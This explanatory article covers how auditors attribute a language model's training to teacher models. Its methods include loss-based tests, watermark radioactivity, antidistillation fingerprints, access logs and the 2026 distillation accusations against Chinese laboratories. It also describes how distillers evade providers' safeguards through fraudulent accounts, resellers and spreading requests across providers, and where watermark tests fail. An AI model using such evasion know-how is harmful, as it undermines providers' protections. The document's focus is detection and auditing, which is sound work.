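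Nemotron 3 Super trained on a maths dataset written partly by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was itself distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If R1's style turned up in Nemotron, at least some of it could have come through the intermediate model.

Such overlaps are probably common, because developers keep using the same few models. In total, ModSleuth recovered 70 cases in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct generated, rewrote, filtered or judged data, and 43 in which DeepSeek-R1 did. For each release, between 75% and 82% of the dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the release.

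### Why the records are incomplete

Adhikesaven and colleagues call their graph a lower bound because ModSleuth finds only what developers have declared in official sources. It misses private models, unreleased datasets and anything else left undocumented. Comparisons between models are also misleading, because an open project such as Olmo 3 appears to have hundreds of dependencies and a sparsely documented model only a few.

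Testing the model itself can't fill all of these gaps. For example, filtering changes which texts a student sees but not how they are worded. A student that learned a filtered collection perfectly would have only a slightly lower loss on each remaining text than one that learned the whole collection. If the filter kept 1% of the texts, the difference on a 500-token text would be 0.009 nats per token. A teacher's share of a mixture barely affects its score for the same reason.

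Real students generalise, so a filter can have a larger effect than this. A filter that prefers textbook-like pages will probably make the student write more like a textbook. That style would reveal the filter's criteria but not which model applied them, because another model with the same instructions might have chosen much the same pages.

Judging is similar, except that a judge can influence the student repeatedly over a long run of reinforcement learning. For instance, Qwen3-32B scored some of Olmo 3's answers to prompts without a checkable solution.

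### Adding relatives to the candidate pool

To see how well the tests separate a teacher from its relatives, Jang and colleagues used the seven public students of DeepSeek-R1 from earlier experiments, the six R1-Distill models and s1.1-32B. They first tested each student against the usual ten candidates, which included R1 but none of its students. They then added the other six students to the pool, making 16 candidates. R1 was the right answer both times. The table shows how often each method chose it:

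| Method | 10 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 7/7 | 6/7 |
| SCOUT | 7/7 | 1/7 |
| SCOUT without calibration | 7/7 | 1/7 |
| PoS Templates | 5/7 | 1/7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as a judge of style | 6/7 | 1/7 |
| Solar Pro 4 as a judge of style | 7/7 | 1/7 |

Every text-only method fell to one correct answer in seven. Identifying R1's family and then picking a member at random would give the same average, because the expanded pool always contained R1 and six of its students. The text-only methods may therefore still have identified the family without distinguishing its members.

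A student might look more like its siblings than like its teacher. The R1-Distill models are all smaller models imitating R1, and some were built on closely related base models, so they probably fall short of R1 in similar ways. A method that looks for the most similar text may then correctly choose a sibling, even though the sibling did not teach the student.

DistillDetect did much better because it measures change since an earlier checkpoint. Its result is encouraging, but all seven students were trained on R1's outputs. A method that tends to pick the original model in a family would also do well here, but it would wrongly name R1 when a developer had used one of R1's students instead. Training a few models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with R1 among the candidates, would show whether DistillDetect can identify the direct teacher in that case too.

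Until someone has tested this, an auditor with only text should treat close relatives as one candidate and report a match with the family, such as "R1 or a model that learned from it". Grouping relatives also keeps a match from looking inconclusive just because two of them have similar scores. The auditor should define the families before looking at the scores, to avoid grouping whichever candidates happened to score well.

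### Why calibration does not solve this

SCOUT's calibration corrects for candidates that tend to be close to any model. Jang and colleagues prove that such a correction cannot, in general, remove closeness specific to one student-candidate pair.

Here is an invented example. A taught B, and two students have these distances:

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Actual teacher | A | B |
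| Base model | Same as B's | Unrelated to B's |
| Distance from A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Distance from B | 0.22 | 0.26 |

The first student is especially close to B because the two share a base model as well as a teacher. SCOUT corrects the distances from B by subtracting one number and dividing by another, and both numbers are the same for every student tested against the same pool. Whatever their values, the first student stays closer to B than the second does, and the two students stay equally distant from A. Any such correction that rightly makes B the closest candidate for the second student therefore also makes B the closest for the first, which is wrong.

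More candidates or more prompts wouldn't change this. The auditor needs information about the particular student, which an earlier checkpoint can supply. Suppose that before distillation the first student was 0.60 from A and 0.40 from B. Training then moved it 0.30 towards A and only 0.18 towards B, so A is the better candidate. If the second student started 0.55 from both, it moved 0.25 towards A and 0.29 towards B. Comparing the changes gives the right answer for both students. DistillDetect makes the same kind of comparison using losses instead of distances.

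The proof is about what can be corrected using the candidates alone, so it doesn't explain the whole result with 16 candidates. SCOUT did equally badly there without any calibration. The relatives' text was too similar for the calibration to compensate.

### Three models with unknown teachers

Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to three models, or families of models, whose teachers are not publicly known. In each case, the leading candidates may be related to one another:

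| Model tested | Reference | Highest-ranked candidates |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1, clearly ahead of the rest |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, both near the top |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

They treat all of these results as preliminary. The three cases also differ greatly in how good the reference is.

#### QwQ-32B

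QwQ-32B is the strongest case because the reference is an earlier preview of the same model, and R1 came out between the two. The preview already reasoned at length, so the result is unlikely to mean only that QwQ-32B had learned to reason.

Several of the nine candidates, including GPT-OSS-120B and both Claude Opus models, came out after QwQ-32B, so their released versions could not have taught it. They are still useful as controls. For example, R1's lead over GPT-OSS suggests that QwQ-32B had moved towards something more specific than reasoning text in general.

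Even so, the route is uncertain. R1's weights are public, so other people could generate its responses and publish them, and s1.1-32B was trained on such a dataset. Alibaba could also have used a dataset like that, or the outputs of one of R1's students. None of those students was in the pool, and the experiment with 16 candidates shows that leaving them out can make the identification of a teacher look more certain than it is.

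QwQ-32B-Preview was also missing from the pool, because the researchers excluded close variants of the model they were testing. This leaves open the possibility that QwQ-32B was trained on more of the preview's own text, which would also have made R1's text more probable if R1 and the preview produced similar text. The researchers' next case gives some support for this explanation.

#### DeepSeek-R1

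With R1 as the student, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. Both came out before R1, so either could have been a teacher. R1 could also have learned from QwQ-32B-Preview after QwQ-32B-Preview had learned from o1, or all three could have learned similar patterns from other sources.

The reference is much weaker here because DeepSeek-MoE-16B is an older, far smaller base model, and R1 is not a later checkpoint of it. As in the controlled tests that used base models as references, the difference between the two models includes almost everything DeepSeek did to create a modern assistant.

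DeepSeek-V3-Base, the public model DeepSeek built R1 on, would be a closer reference. It would separate the effects of R1's post-training from those of pretraining, but it would also hide the influence of any o1 text already in V3's pretraining data. Running the test with both references would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of reference.

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling American models, so it has an interest in the answer. It also helped fund the paper and employs one of its authors. This is a good reason for a group without ties to either company to repeat the measurements, though it does not make them wrong.

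#### GPT-OSS

GPT-2 XL, from 2019, is too old to be a reliable reference, so the ranking is weak evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on competitors' outputs.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on the output of its own reasoning models. o1 was among the candidates and ranked low, but an outside auditor can collect only its answers and summaries of its reasoning, while OpenAI has the full reasoning. If GPT-OSS learned from that full reasoning, and R1 and the preview happen to resemble it, these relatives could rank above o1, the actual teacher, because the auditor can see their reasoning.

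### The o1 character test on R1 and GPT-OSS

The researchers also ran their o1 character test on R1 and GPT-OSS. A positive gap means that the loss has fallen more on o1's original characters than on the codes that replace them. These are some of the gaps, with the p-value for a gap greater than zero:

| Model | Reference | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's outputs | Their own base models | 0.057 to 0.073 | Below $10^{-15}$ |
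| Gemma-3-12B-it (control) | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.037 | $5.0\times10^{-11}$ |
| Gemma-3-27B-it (control) | Gemma-2-27B-it | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-3-27B-PT (control) | Gemma-2-27B | 0.007 | 0.0005 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 | $8.5\times10^{-16}$ |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 | $2.7\times10^{-16}$ |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-2 XL | 0.510 | $1.3\times10^{-13}$ |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 | $3.5\times10^{-8}$ |

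All three Gemma-3 controls have statistically significant gaps, although Rawat and colleagues did not expect any of them to have trained on o1's outputs. Significance therefore can't be the criterion, so they rely on the size of the gap, and by that measure R1 and GPT-OSS stand out. R1's gap is about 13 times the largest gap among the students known to have trained on o1's outputs.

That gap is almost suspiciously large. R1 may have seen much more of o1's text than those students, which trained on only 1,000 examples. But the gap also depends on the reference model. For GPT-OSS-120B, it falls from 0.831 to 0.321 when GPT-OSS-20B replaces GPT-2 XL as the reference.

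The three results for GPT-OSS are not independent, either. The gap is a difference between the student and the reference, so the third result can be calculated from the other two (0.831 − 0.510 = 0.321). If both GPT-OSS models learned these characters from the same source, using one as the reference for the other removes what they share from the gap.

The controls were too easy for these cases. Each control's reference was a slightly older model from the same family, whereas R1 and GPT-OSS had much more distant references. A fairer control would be a model such as Llama-3.3-70B with GPT-2 XL as its reference. If it also had a gap of 0.8, the result for GPT-OSS would mean little. All the controls also came from American companies. R1 needs at least one from a Chinese company, because a model trained on a lot of Chinese text may handle characters outside the basic English set differently.

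Even a well-controlled gap would not show how o1's habits reached GPT-OSS or R1. OpenAI could have routinely passed them to GPT-OSS, and R1 could have learned them from another model or from web pages containing ChatGPT's text.

### Evidence that can separate the routes

Some further evidence can rule routes out. Suppose that A came out in January and B, which learned from A, in June. The auditor has versions of the student from March and September:

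| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The March version already resembles A | A or a dataset that A wrote, but not the released B |
| Only the September version does, and it has habits that A and B share | Any of the routes |
| Only the September version does, and it also has habits found only in B | B or a dataset that B wrote, perhaps together with A |

Dated checkpoints are especially useful if they fall between the releases of two relatives. Release order alone is less useful, because it can exclude a candidate that did not exist yet but can't distinguish between two that were both available. It doesn't help with R1 and the R1-Distill models, because DeepSeek released them together. Public dates can also mislead when the student's developer owns the suspected teacher, since a company can use its own model long before releasing it. The auditor should keep candidates that appeared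 too late in the test as controls, but not count them as possible teachers.

#### Habits that only one relative has

A student copies its teacher imperfectly and keeps some habits of its own, so even close relatives differ. Rawat and colleagues found "I've got this problem" in 35 of 200 maths answers by QwQ-32B-Preview. Jang and colleagues found that R1's characteristic openings include a similar phrase, "Alright, so I have". If a student often used the preview's phrase, and R1 and its other students rarely did, that would be evidence that the preview was the direct teacher.

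A missing phrase is weaker evidence than a shared one. The preview itself used this phrase in only 17.5% of those answers, and a developer can remove catchphrases before training or use a prompt that prevents them. The auditor also needs to check that the student's base model did not already use the phrase. Ideally, the auditor should choose the phrases on one set of prompts and test them on another, because a search through thousands of phrases will find a few that match by chance.

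If the student's base model is available, the auditor can train three small groups of students from it, one on A's outputs, one on B's, and one on both. The auditor could then check the suspect for the phrases and scores that reliably separate the groups. If the tests can't distinguish A's students from B's, they can't identify the direct teacher, and the auditor should report only the family.

#### Training records

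Records are often the only way to show that a teacher influenced a model through a dataset. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that 23.5% of the dependencies in their full graph appeared only in training code, and 30.5% only in technical reports. An auditor who reads the paper but not the code can therefore miss a teacher. DR Tulu is nearly an example of this. The names of the models that generated one set of preference data for Olmo 3 appeared in the dataset filenames in a training script.

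The auditor also needs the version of the data that the developer used. After training one Olmo 3 model, the developers replaced some documents in its public reproduction dataset with removal markers, so a copy downloaded today could differ from the original training data. Dated scripts, dataset versions and file hashes (short codes that change when a file changes) help establish which data went into each stage.

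If those records contain a public dataset with A's responses, the student could resemble A even if its developer never queried A. The developer could still have collected more responses directly, so the auditor should test whether the dataset is enough to explain the resemblance. If A's style is much stronger on subjects that the dataset doesn't cover, the dataset is probably not the whole explanation.

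## Adding evidence from the teacher's owner

Training records usually belong to the student's developer, who may not want to share them. The teacher's owner controls how the teacher generates text, so it can hide a statistical mark in the text beforehand. It can also keep records of who queried the teacher. A mark can show that the teacher's text reached a student's training data. It can't show who collected the text, which access records can, although those records don't show what the collector did with it.

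### How a watermark passes into a student

A text watermark is hidden in word choices that don't matter to the reader. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". The watermark makes this choice depend on a secret key and the last few words, rather than on a random number as usual. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text fits the resulting pattern.

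In one common design, the software combines the key with the preceding tokens, called the window, to pick a "green list" of tokens from the vocabulary. It then makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens from that list. Each window has its own green list, unrelated to the others. Marked text contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that students can inherit this bias. A watermark is usually called *radioactive* if it gives a model trained on the marked text a detectable token bias, as in *TextSeal* (2026). Sander and colleagues had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions with answers, using green lists that covered a quarter of the vocabulary, and trained Llama-1-7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked text.

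Counting green tokens in the student's ordinary output hardly works. The student learned the bias only for windows that occurred in its training data, and for other windows its choices have nothing to do with the key. With access to the student's weights, the owner can instead do this:

1. Take marked text from the teacher, ideally text that the student trained on.
2. Feed it to the student and record which token the student predicts at each position.
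3. Count each combination of window and prediction only once, and skip windows that already occurred earlier in the text.
4. Test whether more than a quarter of the predictions are green.

Step 3 prevents false alarms, because a student that has just read marked text may copy its patterns. In a version of the test that uses only the student's output, models not trained on marked text had an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ without this precaution and 0.42 with it.

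The test needs a lot of text. If a student's predictions are green 25.5% of the time instead of 25%, 1,000 predictions would contain about five extra green tokens, too few to distinguish from chance. Among 225,000 predictions there would be about 1,125 extra, an excess of 5.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance about twice in 100 million tests.

The owner's access records make the test much stronger, because they may contain the very text the student trained on. The table shows how much of the training text had to carry the mark for a p-value below $10^{-5}$:

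| Access to the student | Owner has the training text | Owner has only similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | 5% |
| Text output only | 1% | 10% |

The owner's records don't have to be precise. In a test with open weights and 5% marked training data, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ when 0.1% of the owner's saved text had gone into the student, $10^{-16}$ when 5% had, and below $10^{-30}$ when 10% had. Narrowing the logs to the right accounts therefore gives the owner a much clearer result from the same mark.

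Chang and colleagues developed a text-only test that doesn't require exact windows to recur. They take a small fixed model and calculate how its weights must change to make the suspect's text more probable. They do the same for text the teacher writes under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that text from unrelated models also produces, they check whether the changes for the suspect's text are closer to those for the real key than to those for the decoys. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of 1,200 students when the mark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The text-only test by Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1%.

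These students were trained on maths solutions, and the result depended heavily on the prompts. In a separate group of 100 students, with a one-token mark and a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected all of them when the prompts were problems from the collection they had trained on, 14% when the prompts were easier school maths, and 1% when they were conversation. A negative result on one subject is therefore little evidence about another.

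### Antidistillation fingerprinting

An ordinary green list raises the score of every green token by the same amount, $\delta$. Some green tokens make no sense in context, so raising their scores can damage the text. It is also inefficient, because a student is unlikely to learn to use those tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore designed antidistillation fingerprinting, a mark that concentrates on the tokens a student is most likely to learn.

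The owner can't know which model someone will train on the text, so a small proxy model stands in for the student. At each step, the key and the last two tokens determine a green list $S$ that covers half the vocabulary. If the proxy gives token $t$ the probability $q_t$, the software adds $\lambda\Delta_t$ to the teacher's score for that token, where

$$\Delta_t=q_t\,\big(\mathbb 1[t\in S]-L\big),\qquad L=\sum_{i\in S}q_i$$

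The term $\mathbb 1[t\in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, $L$ is the total probability that the proxy already gives to green tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the mark. The mark raises the probability of green tokens and lowers that of all others, in both cases in proportion to $q_t$.

Ideally, the adjustment would measure how much training the proxy on token $t$ would raise $L$. Calculating this exactly would require a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every direction of change in the proxy's scores matters equally, which is exactly true if only the proxy's last layer can change. The formula above is then the slope of $L$ with respect to the score of token $t$.

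To see the difference between the two marks, suppose only two tokens are possible, one of them green, and the teacher and proxy agree on their probabilities. I use $\delta=5$ and $\lambda=64$ because the teacher in the experiments solved about 80% of its maths problems at either setting.

| Green token's original probability | With the ordinary mark | With the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
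| 1% | 60% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.1% |

If both tokens are plausible, either mark makes the teacher choose the green one. If the green token is probably a mistake, the ordinary mark often makes the teacher choose it anyway, while the fingerprint has little effect.

#### Testing the student

To test a student, the owner cuts marked text at many different points and has the student predict the next token after each cut. No two of these contexts may end in the same two tokens. If the student's weights are open, the owner adds up the probability that the student gives to green tokens. Otherwise, the owner samples one token per context and counts the green ones. Sampling this way requires an API that can continue a partial answer, which not every provider allows.

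If $g$ is the average green share over $n$ contexts, a cautious p-value is

$$p=e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

A student with a green share of 52% would get a p-value of 0.20 from 2,000 contexts and 0.0003 from 10,000. The calculation needs no control students because the key is random, so a model whose training was unrelated to the key should choose green tokens half the time, whatever its style.

Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy. The students trained on the teacher's solutions to 7,473 school maths problems. In the most demanding test, the student was a different model from the proxy (Llama-3.2-3B) and the owner could see only its text. The researchers compared 100 students trained on marked text with 100 trained on the same teacher's unmarked text. At the strictest threshold, with no false positives, the fingerprint detected 55% of the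 students trained on marked text, compared with 24% for the ordinary mark.

Zero false positives in 100 students is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The test was also easier than an audit in one respect, because the owner generated the test text from the same problems as the students' training text, though without having that exact text. A real owner would need some idea of what the developer had asked the teacher.

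#### The cost in quality

Marking the teacher's outputs strongly enough to reach the 55% detection rate ($\lambda=140$) substantially reduced its accuracy, to 67% of the problems. The teacher solved about 80% with a weaker mark ($\lambda=64$) and 52% with a stronger one ($\lambda=256$). The ordinary mark reduced accuracy by a similar amount and had a much lower detection rate, so the fingerprint is an improvement, but few companies would serve all their customers a model that had lost this much accuracy.

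Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark only responses to requests that already look like distillation. This limits the damage, but the mark works only if the access records lead the owner to suspect the right accounts while they are still collecting text. A legitimate customer under suspicion would get worse answers.

Other marks avoid this drawback. Claude's watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, leaves the token probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random numbers used to select tokens. Anthropic found no effect on quality in internal tests. It introduced the watermark to comply with EU rules on labelling AI text and did not mention distillation in its announcement. But Chang and colleagues tested a SynthID mark and detected at least 96% of the students trained entirely on marked text, at a false positive rate of 1%.

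Claude's watermark is sparser in code, where fewer words are interchangeable, and code is among the outputs distillers most often want. Anthropic announced the watermark only in August 2026, for future models first, so it can't help settle accusations about text collected before then.

### Several teachers, later training and judges

In principle, marks suit students with several teachers, because each owner tests for its own key and doesn't need to compare candidates. Neither Xu's group nor Chang's tested this, since each of their students had one teacher. The closest experiment is in *Leave No TRACE* (2025), which used marked datasets instead of marked teachers. A model trained on two datasets with different keys showed both marks, with p-values of $3.2\times10^{-129}$ and $5.8\times10^{-45}$, while the wrong keys gave values near 1. One dataset contained maths problems and the other, called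 Med, presumably contained medical text. A student whose two teachers had answered the same prompts would be a harder test.

Dilution is a bigger worry. With a three-token window, Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked, so it could easily miss a minor teacher.

Xu and colleagues tested only one stage of training. Later training weakens some marks, but Sander and colleagues still detected theirs after a second fine-tuning, and Chang and colleagues detected theirs after reinforcement learning.

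A mark also doesn't show whether the text came directly from the teacher or through web pages or a public dataset. A student of A might even pass a faint version of A's mark to its own students. A mark that the owner puts only into responses to suspected accounts would be more informative, because that text should not appear elsewhere unless the account holder shared it.

Judging a student's answers usually leaves little evidence, but owners can mark even a model that only judges. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students by reinforcement learning on scores from an outside judge model, so the students never saw text written by the judge. The judge had secret preferences, for instance between two equally valid ways of structuring a program. It raised a good answer's score by 5% of the scale if the answer fitted the preference and lowered it by the same amount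 if the answer took the alternative. The students picked up these preferences. In the two settings where Li and colleagues calibrated a detection test, the test flagged all eight marked students and none of 40 unrelated models.

### What Anthropic published in February 2026

Access records have been central to the public accusations so far. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

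| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | Grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

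Anthropic also compared IP addresses and, in some cases, had confirmation from other companies that had observed the same actors. It released a new model during MiniMax's campaign and saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to it within 24 hours.

These claims are specific and would be strong evidence if outsiders could check them, but Anthropic described its logs without publishing them. This is understandable, since the logs contain private data and would show distillers how Anthropic identifies them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same post to argue for export controls. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an American policy report from October 2026, adds Anthropic's later figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba. It classes all these numbers as providers' allegations that nobody has independently verified.

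Attribution is also harder than the round numbers make it look, because Anthropic had to decide which requests belonged to which laboratory. According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed laboratory requests with those of unrelated customers.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of influence. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only about 1% of the total, but 1,000 examples were enough to leave a clear trace in Rawat and colleagues' small student models. But a developer may discard most of what it collects. DeepSeek also used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers. If it used only the grades, its models could have learned from Claude without training on Claude's text.

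### The joint advisory of September 2026

Three US agencies made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok model families. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

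The agencies listed suspected teachers for each company and sometimes matched them to a particular student. For example, they wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o. This is more useful to an auditor than a total number of exchanges, because the auditor can add those models to the candidate pool. But the entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot give only names, dates and capabilities, without supporting logs or test results.

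The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used 12 models to train R1 and V3, but several of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they can't have taught the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. In that case the claim could be true, but it would be unclear which student had which teacher.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-OSS-20B, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot could have used it without an OpenAI account, so OpenAI would have no record of that use.

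If the claim about Kimi K3 is right, it also affects models that the agencies' accusations did not cover. The K2 Team used Kimi K3 to generate demonstrations for K2-Horizon's final round of SFT. Some of Claude's habits could have reached K2-Horizon this way even if the K2 Team never queried Claude, and Anthropic's logs would not show this transfer.

### Replies, and how much distillation explains

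The clearest replies have come from Chinese officials, not the accused companies. China's embassy called a similar White House accusation in April baseless, according to Particle.news' *White House Says China Is Running 'Industrial-Scale' Campaigns*. The Chinese side gave a more detailed answer at talks in Chengdu in July, a US official told Reuters for its investigation, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to the official.

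Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper is better evidence of training than an access log because it comes from the student's own developers. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

In another paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on about 5,000 answers they had selected from OpenAI's o1. An auditor who found traces of o1 in the resulting model could easily conclude, wrongly, that Alibaba had put them there.

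People disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none of the evidence so far can settle the question. SCSP points out that test scores alone can't show how much of a model's improvement came from distillation and how much from the developer's own work.

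### From collecting text to breaking a rule

An accusation of improper distillation usually combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone collected the outputs | Access logs, payment details, IP addresses | What the collector did with them |
| The developer trained on them | A mark in the student, datasets and training scripts, the developer's own papers | How the developer got them |
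| They changed the model | Checkpoints from before and after, or training runs with and without the outputs | Whether the developer was allowed to use them |
| The use broke a rule | Terms, licences and laws in force at the time, and who had agreed to them | Whether the rule is fair or enforceable |

A mark in the student's text is evidence that the student was trained on the teacher's text and that this training changed the student's choice of words. But a slight preference for "overcast" over "grey" doesn't show that the student became better at coding. Measuring the effect on coding would require training the model again without the teacher's text, which normally only the developer can do.

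Small doubts about each claim add up. An auditor might be 95% sure that a company collected the text, 90% sure that it trained on the text if so, and 80% sure that this training, if it happened, made a noticeable difference. The probability that all three are true is then about 68%.

Some violations do not require all four claims. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so opening an account under a false identity to get around this could break its rules even if nobody trained on the answers. But collecting answers does not by itself violate a ban on training competing models. AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's ban has exceptions, and Anthropic can give permission. A developer who downloaded a public dataset may never have agreed to either company's terms.

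One provider's logs don't cover a student's other teachers. Anthropic can count a company's exchanges with Claude, but not the company's exchanges with GPT or Gemini, its use of public models on its own computers, or the data it buys. Anthropic's records would look the same whether Claude supplied 5% or 95% of a student's outside training text. The three agencies believe that the accused companies deliberately spread their requests across providers, and they recommend that providers share information. Providers' reports already overlap to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Google also reported a campaign that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

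Even complete logs from every provider would miss public models and datasets. For those, an auditor still needs documents, such as the ones ModSleuth searches, and tests of the student.

### Wording a finding about two teachers

Suppose that an auditor examines version 2 of a model called S and suspects two teachers, A and B. A's owner marks its text and has let the auditor inspect its logs. B's owner has provided nothing. Version 1 of S, from before the suspected collection, is still available, and the auditor has tested ten candidates in all. The report could then say:

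> Version 2 of S very probably trained on text that A generated. On maths prompts, its output matched A's secret key better than all 999 decoy keys (p = 0.001), while version 1's output did not. The mark alone does not show how the developer got the text, but A's logs contain 1.8 million exchanges, made between March and May, from accounts that share payment details with the developer. We do not know how many of these exchanges the developer used. Version 2 probably also trained on text from B or a close relative of B. Between versions 1 and 2, its answers to everyday questions moved towards B's style on both of our prompt sets, and moved further than those of any of the 200 control students that we trained on A's text but not on B's (p = 0.005). This p-value is approximate because the controls are much smaller than S. Version 2 moved almost as far towards B-mini, which learned from B, and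 we cannot tell which of the two was the source. We have no evidence that the developer queried either model. Both results remain significant after correction for the ten candidates we tested. We make no finding about the other eight, and any of them, or models we did not test, may also have contributed. We did not measure how much A or B contributed to version 2's abilities, or what share of its training data came from either. A's terms prohibited training competing models on its outputs throughout this period. If the developer controlled the accounts and trained on the text collected through them, it broke those terms. We make no finding on whether any use of B's text broke a rule.
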